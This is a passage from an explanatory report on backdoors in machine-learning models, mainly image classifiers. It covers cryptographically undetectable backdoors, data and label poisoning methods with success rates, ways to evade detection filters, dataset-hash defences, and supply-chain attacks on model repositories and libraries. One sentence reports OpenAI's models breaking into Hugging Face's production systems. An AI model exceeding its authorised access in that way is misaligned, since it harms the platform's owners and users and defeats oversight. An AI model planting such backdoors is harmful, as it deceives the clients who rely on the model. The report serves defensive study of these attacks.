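must be negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows. The security parameter is a number the attacker can raise to make the backdoor harder to find, much like the length of an encryption key. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

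How strong this property is depends on what the algorithm may examine:

- With *statistic access*, it receives only averages, such as the model's accuracy. This is all that the client's acceptance test uses.
- With *black-box* access, it can submit any inputs it likes and see the answers.
- With *white-box* access, it receives the complete model, including every weight.

Here, "black-box" and "white-box" describe the checker's access to the model, not the attacker's. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability, because someone who has the complete model can also run it on any input.

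### A backdoor that only a secret key can open

The construction for black-box access works with any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues first explain it with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the input values into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n zeros and ones. For each group, the network computes whether the number of non-negative values is odd or even. If all n results match the pattern, the network gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it behaves normally.

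An ordinary input matches the pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The paper suggests an n of about 2,048, which makes p in the sampling formula about 1 in 10⁶¹⁶. No feasible amount of random testing would find a match. The attacker, who knows the pattern, can make any input match by changing the sign of at most n values.

But anyone who reads the secret pattern out of the network can use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, which software companies use to show that an update is theirs. The owner of a private key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge a new one.

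The backdoored network treats part of its input as a message w, one bit as the attacker's desired answer y, and another part as a signature σ:

- if σ is a valid signature of w and y, the network gives the answer y;
- otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer.

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs w and y with the private key and writes the signature into the input. Testers without that key have only a negligible chance of submitting a valid signature, so the two classifiers will almost certainly behave identically in all their tests. Even someone who has the weights, which include the public key, cannot find an input on which the classifiers differ. Collecting triggered inputs that the attacker has already used does not help either, because their signatures are not valid for other messages.

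The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

The construction has practical weaknesses. Someone who examines the weights may well find the part of the network that checks signatures, which would be suspicious even if nobody could use it. The construction also builds a new network around the old one, so a client that enforces its own architecture would block it unless the trainer managed to fit the signature check into the layers the client specified.

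The trigger is also a precise set of small changes to the input values. Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that screens loan applications. An applicant can make such changes there by choosing the last digits of the requested amount. A camera would be unlikely to reproduce such fine changes from a sticker on a road sign, although Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor tolerate some disturbance.

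### Tampering only with the random numbers

White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, because the weights themselves must look innocent. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve it for a kind of network called random Fourier features, which computes

answer(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a normal distribution and the shift bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps both fixed and trains only the output weights wᵢ.

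A malicious trainer chooses a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Suppose gᵢ·s = k + ½ for some whole number k. Adding s to the input then changes the cosine as follows:

cos(2π(gᵢ·(x + s) + bᵢ)) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) + (2k + 1)π) = −cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too, whatever output weights training found. The small deviations from exact halves do not matter as long as the original sum was not extremely close to zero, which the proof assumes.

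The tampered vectors lie in thin parallel layers, which is why cryptographers call their distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only along the direction of s. Detecting whether such a direction exists is a version of the continuous learning with errors problem. An efficient method for solving it would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these is finding nearly the shortest step from one lattice point to another. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers and rely on that difficulty in new encryption standards.

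A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The trainer hides a direction, involving only a few of the input values, in which the random weights vary more than they normally would. Moving the input in this direction raises the hidden layer's output. Detecting the direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis. This is assumed to be hard because the planted clique problem, finding a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random graph, is also assumed to be hard.

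In both constructions, the trainer can use the client's images, labels and training procedure exactly as agreed. It tampers only with the random numbers, and it can show them to the client afterwards because no efficient test distinguishes them from untampered ones. A client with proof that the trainer followed the whole procedure could still receive a backdoored model if nobody checked where the random numbers came from.

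These backdoors are easier to copy than the signature-based one. The trigger is always the same vector s, so anyone who obtains an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find s and use it on any other input.

### How far the proofs reach

The white-box proofs from 2022 do not cover an ordinarily trained convolutional network. They apply only to networks whose hidden layer has random weights that stay fixed during training. Ordinary training starts from random weights but changes them all, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive those changes. They describe their result as a proof of concept.

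*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof is easier for a single layer with a known random distribution, because it is clear what honest weights should look like. In a network with many layers, changing one layer affects the signals in every later layer. The paper also notes that the 2022 work included no experiments on a real architecture.

The backdoor for random Fourier features may also give the attacker little advantage over someone without the key, even though it remains hidden. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the planted one. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

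The proofs of undetectability cover only specially designed backdoors. Most backdoors in experiments come from training on false labels, and no such proof exists for them. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a test that detects every backdoor in every kind of model. They also limit attempts to certify that a model has no adversarial examples, because a malicious trainer could return a model that looks the same as an honestly trained, perfectly robust one but has an adversarial example close to every input.

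### Controlling the random numbers

Since detection can fail, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that do not depend on it. One is verified delegation, in which the trainer proves that it ran the agreed procedure. To stop the trainer from tampering with the random numbers used in training, the client could supply them, demand a proof that the trainer drew them correctly, or have several servers generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

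Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training alone, and the proof helps only if the client knows exactly which training procedure it wants. A client that hires a trainer for its expertise expects the trainer to choose the architecture and settings. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case to future work.

### Further training

The client could also train the delivered model a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor, but this may not work against the signature construction. The client's images contain no valid signatures, so the part of the network that checks signatures always gives the same output. As a result, the extra training typically leaves that part's weights unchanged.

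Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a malicious trainer can make any network resist further training completely. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final neuron that outputs the majority answer. Changing any single weight slightly affects at most one copy, so the majority stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how the output responds to a slight change in that weight alone. Since the output doesn't respond to any of these changes, every weight stays as it is.

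A client would probably notice this trick, because the network is about three times as large as it should be and further training has no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues did not establish whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training.

### Adding noise to the input

Goldwasser and colleagues' third proposal changes how the client uses the model. The client makes many copies of each input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's outputs. For a model h with outputs between −1 and 1, and noise t with standard deviation σ, the client uses

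h_avg(x) = average of h(x + t) over many draws of t

Two similar inputs have almost the same set of noisy copies, so their averages must also be similar. The theorem states that

|h_avg(x) − h_avg(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. This holds for any model, however malicious its trainer. If the trigger changes the input by much less than σ, it cannot change the averaged output by much.

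More noise also makes the model less accurate. If each input has d values, the inputs are spread evenly over some region, and the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average error can grow by up to 2Lσ√d. The client can measure the actual loss of accuracy on its own images. The client also has to run the model many times per image. By the paper's formula, about 740 runs are enough to bring the estimate within 0.1 of the true average with 95% confidence, which is a heavy load for a computer in a moving car.

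The guarantee is of little use against stickers. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a patch of ten by ten pixels changes each of the three colour values by 0.5, the distance between the marked and unmarked images is 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7. Guaranteeing that the two outputs differ by less than 1 would then require a noise level σ of about 33, which would obliterate the picture. Weaker noise might still disrupt some backdoors in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this. An attacker who knows the noise level can also design a trigger large enough to withstand it.

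*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness of adding noise to an input and averaging the model's answers. Averaging gives the right answer only if the model is right about most inputs near the original. A malicious trainer can make the model wrong about a chosen input and everything close to it, so the client averages wrong answers. The model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

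### Undetectable backdoors in larger networks

Since 2022, researchers have tried to extend the white-box results to more realistic models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a much wider class of networks by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the method is far too slow for practical use, and that even the honest models in this work have to contain scrambled programs. A client that ordered a standard network would not expect it to contain a scrambled program.

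Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result for networks with many layers. The first layer must multiply the n input values by a fixed random matrix A to produce a smaller number of values, m. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as they don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The trainer picks a secret vector z of plus and minus ones and draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x, the network therefore gives almost the same output for x and x + z, even though the two inputs are clearly different. This is the reverse of the usual backdoor. In a small test with pictures of clothing, the outputs for an ankle boot and its altered copy were much closer than those for two different ankle boots. Such a backdoor could hide a change that should affect the model's output, but it would not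 by itself make the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

This backdoor is statistically undetectable: even with unlimited computing power and access to all the weights, someone can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one only with an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the size of the input and m is the size of the first layer's output. If the first layer reduces the input to a hundredth of its size, the advantage is about 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The assumption that certain lattice problems are hard is needed only to show that nobody but the attacker can efficiently find input pairs nearly as close as the attacker's.

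Two other papers from 2026 study models closer to what a client might download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* uses sparse principal component analysis to hide backdoors in already-trained image classifiers with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* places them in the network's internal representation of the image. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the first as a result about efficient detectors, supported by extensive experiments, and the second as showing resistance to several existing defences in tests. Both papers rely on different assumptions from Bogdanov and colleagues' own work. Resistance to known defences is weaker evidence than a proof, since a new defence might succeed. Still, this work suggests that a client should not count on the restrictions in the 2022 proofs for protection.

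### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a different defence, based on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. They compare their defence to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. Each input on its own looks random, so the chance of a wrong answer is about 15% each time, even if the program always gets x + y itself wrong. All three answers are therefore right at least 55% of the time. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result.

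Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. To get a prediction for an input x*, the client picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x*. It queries the model at those points and extends the line through the two outputs to x*. It repeats this several times and takes the median. Because the client never queries the model at x*, a wrong output planted there has no effect. The method needs no new labelled examples and no access to the weights.

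They prove similar results for polynomials and for certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees. In each case, the corrected predictions are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The client still has to check that the model is accurate on average, and can do so with an ordinary test on random examples.

The guarantees depend on what the correct answers look like and how the inputs are distributed. The method for linear functions assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a known region, and it magnifies the model's errors. For an input of n values, the basic version guarantees predictions within δ only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the model's usual error would have to be about 61,000 times smaller than the error the client will accept. An improved version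 reduces this factor, but only if the errors in the true labels are random and not malicious.

Photographs of roads are not spread evenly over all possible images, and no simple formula in the pixel values separates stop signs from speed-limit signs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models, but the methods do not yet offer any guarantee for a road-sign classifier.

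## Poisoned images and labels from outside suppliers

If someone has tampered with the training images or labels, a client can end up with a backdoored model even when it trains the model itself or hires a trainer it has good reason to trust. Such a client need not worry about hand-edited weights or rigged random numbers, but normal training on the tampered data creates the backdoor without the attacker touching the training code.

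The contract determines what a supplier can change. A firm that sells labelled images controls both the images and the labels, one that sells unlabelled images controls only the images, and a labelling contractor controls only the labels. Researchers have planted backdoors using each of these kinds of access.

### Marked images with false labels

A seller of labelled images can use the original BadNets method by adding images of marked stop signs, labelled "speed limit", to the collection. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) reports that an attacker usually needs to poison less than 1% of the training images for the attack to succeed almost 100% of the time. Many experiments poison far more. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, tests 5%, 10% and 20%, so its results give little indication of how few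 images an attacker needs.

A reviewer who opened one of these images would see a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The error is obvious, although the reviewer might blame a careless labeller. Even if the trigger were too faint to see, the label would still be wrong.

### Marked images with correct labels

A malicious seller of unlabelled pictures cannot add false labels, so it has to mark images that already belong to the category it wants the model to output. For example, the seller could add a small mark to some pictures of speed-limit signs, which the client then correctly labels "speed limit". If training links the mark to that label, the seller can later put the mark on a stop sign to make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign.

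Poisoning correctly labelled images is harder than using false labels. The network can already recognise a speed-limit sign by its shape and digits, so learning the attacker's mark does little to improve its accuracy in training. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that marking correctly labelled images was ineffective by itself, but worked once the images were also hard to classify without the mark. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), whose tests included traffic signs, left the labels unchanged but had to corrupt a larger share of the images.

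In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the attack work with far fewer poisoned images. They looked for a faint pattern that differs as much as possible from the natural variation between photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the pattern they calculated alternates lighter and darker pixels. It changes each pixel by at most 10 of the 255 brightness levels. They added it to 20 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. The attack success rate was 95.7%, and clean accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 94.1% without poisoning. With the same number of images and the same limit on brightness changes, the fixed pattern from the 2019 paper succeeded 0.4% of the time.

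A reviewer would see an ordinary picture with the right label and perhaps a slight texture. The pattern would be hard to produce from the roadside, as would other triggers that cover the whole image. Blurring the pictures also weakens it. Strong blur cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero, but Yang and colleagues brought it back up to 51% to 71% by using a coarser pattern and more poisoned images.

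### False labels on untouched images

A labelling contractor that receives the client's own photographs and returns only labels can still plant a backdoor, even though the trigger never appears in the training images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed this in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*. In their attack, FLIP, the attacker first trains networks in private on ordinary poisoned data, in which images marked with the trigger have false labels, and records how the weights change. The attacker then searches for labels that would make the untouched images change the weights in nearly the same way, and relabels the images for which the search most strongly favours a wrong label. The attack by Shumailov and colleagues works on the same principle, but its attacker selects batches of honest images rather than labels.

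With a faint wave pattern across the image as the trigger and 1,000 false labels in CIFAR-10, or 2% of the total, the attack success rate was 99.4% and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack with 1,500 false labels and reached 99.7%. When they used a small patch as the trigger, they reached only 32.4%, although Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9%. The original trigger has a patch in every corner, while the repeat changed only nine pixels. Small physical marks may therefore be harder to turn into triggers by changing labels alone than the headline results suggest.

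The false labels can look like ordinary mistakes. In an attack meant to turn dogs into cats, Dey and Islam counted 1,416 label changes on pictures of dogs, and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". A reviewer could easily blame these on tired workers. A reviewer would find the labels strange, however, in an attack meant to turn trucks into deer, where 1,297 of the 1,500 changes were on pictures of trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer".

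One crowd worker labels only a small part of a collection, so Jha and colleagues imagine a group of workers acting together. A single contractor that labels everything could act alone. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also allows for a trigger that some ordinary pictures already contain, in which case the attacker needs no access to the camera.

Some clients use another model to produce the labels, which offers some protection against a careless attacker. When Jha and colleagues used a backdoored model with a 99.8% attack success rate to label clean images, a new network trained on those labels had a rate of only 0.2%. However, a version of FLIP designed for this situation did pass the backdoor to the new network.

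### How many poisoned images are enough

The table gives results for attacks on image classifiers. CelebA-8 contains photographs of faces in eight categories, and IN-100 contains larger photographs from 100 categories of ImageNet, a standard research collection. Rows marked "pattern" use the checkerboard with correct labels, and rows marked "labels" use FLIP.

| Dataset | Model | Method | Poisoned examples | Share of training set | Attack success rate |
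|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Pattern | 20 | 0.04% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small, a vision transformer | Pattern | 20 | 0.04% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Small | Pattern | 100 | 0.2% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Pattern | 50 | 0.1% | 96.4% |
| CelebA-8 | ResNet-18 | Pattern | 20 | 0.012% | 100% |
| IN-100 | ResNet-18 | Pattern | 520 | 0.4% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | Labels | 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% |

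Even with only one marked image in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on ResNet-18. The vision transformer was more resistant but less accurate on clean images, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it had too little data to learn either task well. Larger models pretrained on ImageNet were not especially resistant. When the researchers retrained three of them, including one transformer, on the poisoned IN-100 images, the attack succeeded 79% to 85% of the time.

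Adding clean images may not weaken a poisoning attack, although researchers usually report poison as a share of the training set. In the face experiment, 20 poisoned images were enough on CelebA-8, the same number as on CIFAR-10, even though CelebA-8 is more than three times as large. But no fixed number works everywhere. On IN-100 the attack needed 520 images, 40% of the target category, and with 460 the success rate was only 59%. The datasets also differ in image size, subject and number of categories, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of adding clean images. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately for language-model agents and found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, while their share did not. Image classifiers may or may not behave the same way.

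A client should therefore ask suppliers for the number of bad images as well as the percentage. If 99.9% of a million images are clean, the other 1,000 are still far more than some of these attacks used.

### Images that change after someone has checked them

Attackers other than the client's supplier can also poison the images. Many of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because copying the images would cost more and create copyright problems. Each client downloads the images from those addresses. If an address now leads to a different picture, the client receives one that the curator never saw.

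When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and serve new images from the old addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied how easily an attacker could exploit this. They looked up every domain in ten image collections in 2022 and calculated how many images a buyer could control for $1,000.

| Collection | Listed images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Protection at last report |
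|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% | Hashes added |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | Only a hash that tolerates small changes |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | Hashes added |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% | Hashes added |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | Had hashes, but most download tools ignored them |

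At 2023 prices, spending $60 a year on expired domains was enough to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older collections had more expired domains, but new ones were also exposed. On the day COYO-700M came out, a buyer could have taken over 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

The buyer cannot change the captions, but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection. They trained a model that matches images with text, and 60% of their attempts made it misclassify an image they had chosen. The attack used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor, but an attacker could deliver images marked with a trigger by the same route.

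The researchers also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the missing images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned, but found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In one collection, a single domain had both a new owner and changed images, and it served only advertisements.

The researchers notified the maintainers of all ten collections. Six now come with cryptographic hashes of their images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they recorded. But three large collections released after their first report, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

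*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from US and allied security agencies, recommends that curators publish hashes and periodically download the images again to check for changes. It also recommends that clients discard any image that fails the hash check. Its cost figures of $60 and $1,000 date from 2023, so they do not show how much of each collection is for sale today.

### What a dataset hash establishes

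A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly make another file with the same code. A client that checks the hashes will notice if an image has changed since the curator recorded its hash.

The check also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, Carlini and colleagues found 2.9 million still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A client that kept only the matches would lose about two-thirds of the collection. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can alter an image without changing that kind of hash.

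A hash doesn't protect against poison that was already in the data when the curator computed it. For example, Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that malicious edits, timed to be copied before volunteers removed them, could have reached 6.5% of the articles in a copy. A hash of that copy would still match because it was computed with the edits included. Similarly, when a client buys images directly, the seller's hash shows that the files arrived as the seller sent them, but not whether the seller poisoned them.

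The 2025 guidance also recommends that clients require suppliers to certify that their data is free from *known* compromised material. Such a certificate may help in a later dispute, but a supplier could honestly certify data that contains poison it hasn't detected.

### Relabelling a sample

Independent relabelling can expose false labels. The client gives some of the images to a second firm, without the original labels, and compares the results. Suppose the collection has N images, k of them carry false labels planted by an attacker, and the client relabels s images chosen at random. The chance of including at least one of the k is approximately

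1 − (1 − s/N)ᵏ

The first two rows below use the size of the standard German traffic-sign collection, which has 39,209 training images in 43 categories according to *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025). The last row uses a hypothetical collection of a million images.

| Images in the collection | Planted false labels | Chance that 1,000 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
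|---|---|---|---|
| 39,209 | 392 (1%) | Over 99.9% | About 300 |
| 39,209 | 20 | 40% | About 5,450 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 2% | About 139,000 |

Relabelling works well when poison makes up 1% of the collection. With only 20 false labels, the client has to check about 14% of the images for a 95% chance of seeing one. The number of images the client must check therefore grows with the collection, while the number the attacker must poison does not. The experiments with 20 images used correct labels, but false labels make a trigger easier to learn, so an attacker who can use false labels should not need more than 20 images.

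The client could use the same effort better by choosing which categories to check. An attacker who wants the model to read stop signs as speed-limit signs has to put the false labels in the speed-limit category. An average category in the German collection has about 900 images, and relabelling all of them would catch every false label there. The client could do this for the few categories where a mistake would be most dangerous.

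A false label does not prove an attack, because honest labellers also make mistakes. A pattern among the errors is better evidence. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 false labels, about 26 of them on trucks. Relabelling does not help against marked images with correct labels, because a second firm would give them the same labels.

### Filters that use the network's internal values

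Other checks search for poisoned images automatically. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for one organisation to vet public datasets completely. Their detection programme focused on finished models rather than on finding poisoned data, partly because organisations that acquire a model often cannot see its training data.

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering are two well-known filters for clients that have the data. The client trains a network on the suspect images, runs each image through it again and records the values in one of the last layers. These values form a list, r, that reflects how the network represents the image. Marked stop signs and real speed-limit signs may share a label, but the network recognises them by different features, so their lists should differ.

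Activation Clustering divides the lists for each label into groups and looks for one that seems out of place, such as an unusually small group. Spectral Signatures finds the direction v in which the lists for a label vary most and gives each image the score

((r − r̄) · v)²

where r̄ is the average list for that label. The client removes the images with the highest scores and trains again. Both methods assume, as Jia and colleagues explain, that the poisoned images form a separate cluster or lie far from the clean ones.

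An attacker can design the poison to break the assumption that marked images separate from clean ones in the network's internal values. The Adaptive Blend attack keeps the two mixed by partly hiding the marks and giving some marked images their correct labels. A data seller can use this attack because it requires changes only to the dataset.

Very small amounts of poison can also get past newer filters. Yang and colleagues tested PoisonSpot, which was built to find poisoned images with correct labels by tracking how each image affects the weights during training. On their 20 marked images in CIFAR-10, it caught 5% of the poison and wrongly flagged 74% of the clean images. Beatrix, which compares relationships among a network's internal values, gave the poisoned category a score of 1.3, well below its alarm threshold of about 7.4.

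Label-only attacks pose a further problem because the client trains the network on the same labels it wants to check, and the network learns to reproduce them. Dey and Islam measured this with a simple test that counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours, meaning the images most similar in the network's internal values, have a different label. They scored the test by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

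In the dog-to-cat attack, the test scored 0.546 with a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen any of the labels. The test scored 0.995 with the same kind of network as the first when it was trained on correct labels, so the false labels had caused the failure. A client could use a separate image model for the audit, but it would then have to trust that model's supplier.

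Filtering also removes clean data. In the truck-to-deer attack, SPECTRE, a more robust relative of Spectral Signatures, reduced the attack success rate to about 1% but deleted 20% of every category. An audit that used DINOv2 to compare each image with the average for every category deleted only 6%, and the retrained model was more accurate and less vulnerable. But on three harder pairs of categories, about a quarter of the attack remained. This audit was also the first to fail when Dey and Islam let the attacker choose false labels to evade the defence. And because it detects labels that do not fit their images, it is little help when the attacker uses marked images with correct labels.

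All these filters need the images and labels used to train the model. A client that trains in-house has them. If an outside firm runs the training, filtering the data beforehand may still remove a seller's poisoned data, but not anything the trainer adds. Jia and colleagues point out that the client cannot trust the trainer's account of which data it used.

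## Tampered model files, libraries and training servers

A model can be compromised even when the data is clean and the trainer is honest, because its weights also depend on software, servers and websites that other people control. An attacker with access to any of these can replace the finished model file or interfere with the training. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined how easily a replacement could go unnoticed in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained networks, which offered 39 models, mostly for image recognition.

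A typical model had a short web page with its name, a download link and a hash of the weights, the same kind of code that can protect a dataset. The weights were often too large for the page and were usually stored on a separate server. Caffe's download script checked the hash correctly, but 22 of the pages did not list one. The page for Network in Network, an image classifier, listed a hash that did not match the file. That page had 49 stars, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch.

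Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had replaced the weights and forgotten to update the hash. A malicious replacement would have looked the same to users. An attacker could also have avoided a mismatch by editing the Zoo's wiki to link a model to a backdoored copy with its own valid hash. Scripts could convert Caffe models for TensorFlow, Keras and Apple's Core ML, so a tampered model could have spread to those frameworks too.

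### Hostile code and learned backdoors

A "malicious model" can mean a file that runs an attacker's program on the computer that opens it. Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. When a computer loads a pickle file, it follows the file's instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calls to almost any function on the computer.

The other danger is a learned backdoor, which exists only in the model's weights. Loading those weights runs no foreign code and does not harm the computer.

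| | Hostile code | Learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the model file, a script beside it or a library | In the values of the weights |
| When it acts | When someone opens the file or runs the script | When an image with the trigger reaches the model |
| What it affects | The computer, with its passwords, data and other models | The model's answers |
| What may find it | Malware scanners, code review, monitoring of the machine | Tests of the weights or of the model's behaviour |

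A scanner for model files lists the functions that a pickle file would call and flags any that loading a model does not require, such as one that starts another program. Backdoored weights are arrays of numbers of the expected size and call no functions, so the scanner does not flag them. Tests for hidden triggers would not reveal a malicious script stored next to the weights.

Hostile code on a training server could alter the training images or the model's weights and then delete itself. The resulting model file would contain a backdoor that malware scanners would not detect.

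Safer file formats address only the hostile code. A safetensors file, for example, holds a list of array names, types and sizes, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and runs no code from the file. The format can still hold a backdoored network, because the backdoor is in the numbers.

### Code that arrives with a model

Repositories often store scripts and settings alongside the weights, and attackers have exploited this. Reese and colleagues mention models found earlier that ran malicious code, none of which relied on hidden triggers. A larger case followed in May 2026 on Hugging Face, a widely used model repository. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an account called Open-OSS imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text. The imitation copied the original description and included instructions to run a start-up script.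 On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

The fake Privacy Filter model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that figure. The model's script fetched its instructions from a public text-hosting site, so the attackers could change what it installed without changing the repository. A scan of the repository could flag the script but not show what it would download later. Hugging Face has since disabled the model, and the security firm HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script.

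A client can also run a stranger's code without meaning to. Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and audio, should refuse to run Python code stored with a model when its trust_remote_code setting is off. Researchers at Zafran Labs found several ways around this restriction, and The Hacker News lists them under three vulnerability numbers. The library fetched a model in two requests but checked only what arrived in the first.

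One flaw involved a file name that the check overlooked. Another let an attacker change the model's configuration between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Another variant bypassed the check when the client loaded a copy from its own disk. Using safetensors for the weights would not have helped, because the hostile code was in other files.

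Zafran reported the first two flaws in Diffusers on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face fixed the identified variants on 1 May with version 0.38.0, which moved the check to the step that loads the code. No attacks using these flaws were known, but the library had about seven million downloads a month. Clients that cannot update should search downloaded models for unexpected Python files before loading them. Diffusers is not a tool for classifying road signs, but Zafran reported a similar flaw in Transformers, a Hugging Face library that does include image classifiers.

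In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems by exploiting how the platform processed datasets, as Infosecurity Magazine reports.

### The compromised Ultralytics packages

A client that never downloads a finished model still needs software to train one. Ultralytics publishes a Python package for training and running YOLO, a family of networks that find and classify objects in images. The package had 61 million downloads, according to HiddenLayer. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker put a cryptocurrency miner into four releases between 4 and 7 December 2024.

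The attacker used two routes, according to the *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) by PyPI, the main index from which Python users install packages. Ultralytics built its releases automatically on GitHub, and the attacker tampered with cached files used in the build. The project's genuine build process then produced versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 with the miner inside. The attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 directly to PyPI, using an old access token that the project had not cancelled.

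An infected version of Ultralytics, 8.3.41, stayed online for about 12 hours, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024). Version 8.3.42, released three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed, was also infected and was available for an hour.

The attack's documented effect was stolen computing power. But code inside a training library can access the images, labels and weights, so the attackers could also have planted a backdoor in every model trained with an infected version. Training in-house would not have protected a client that installed an infected version. Reading the public source code might not have revealed the attack either, because it targeted the build process.

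### Exposed and shared training servers

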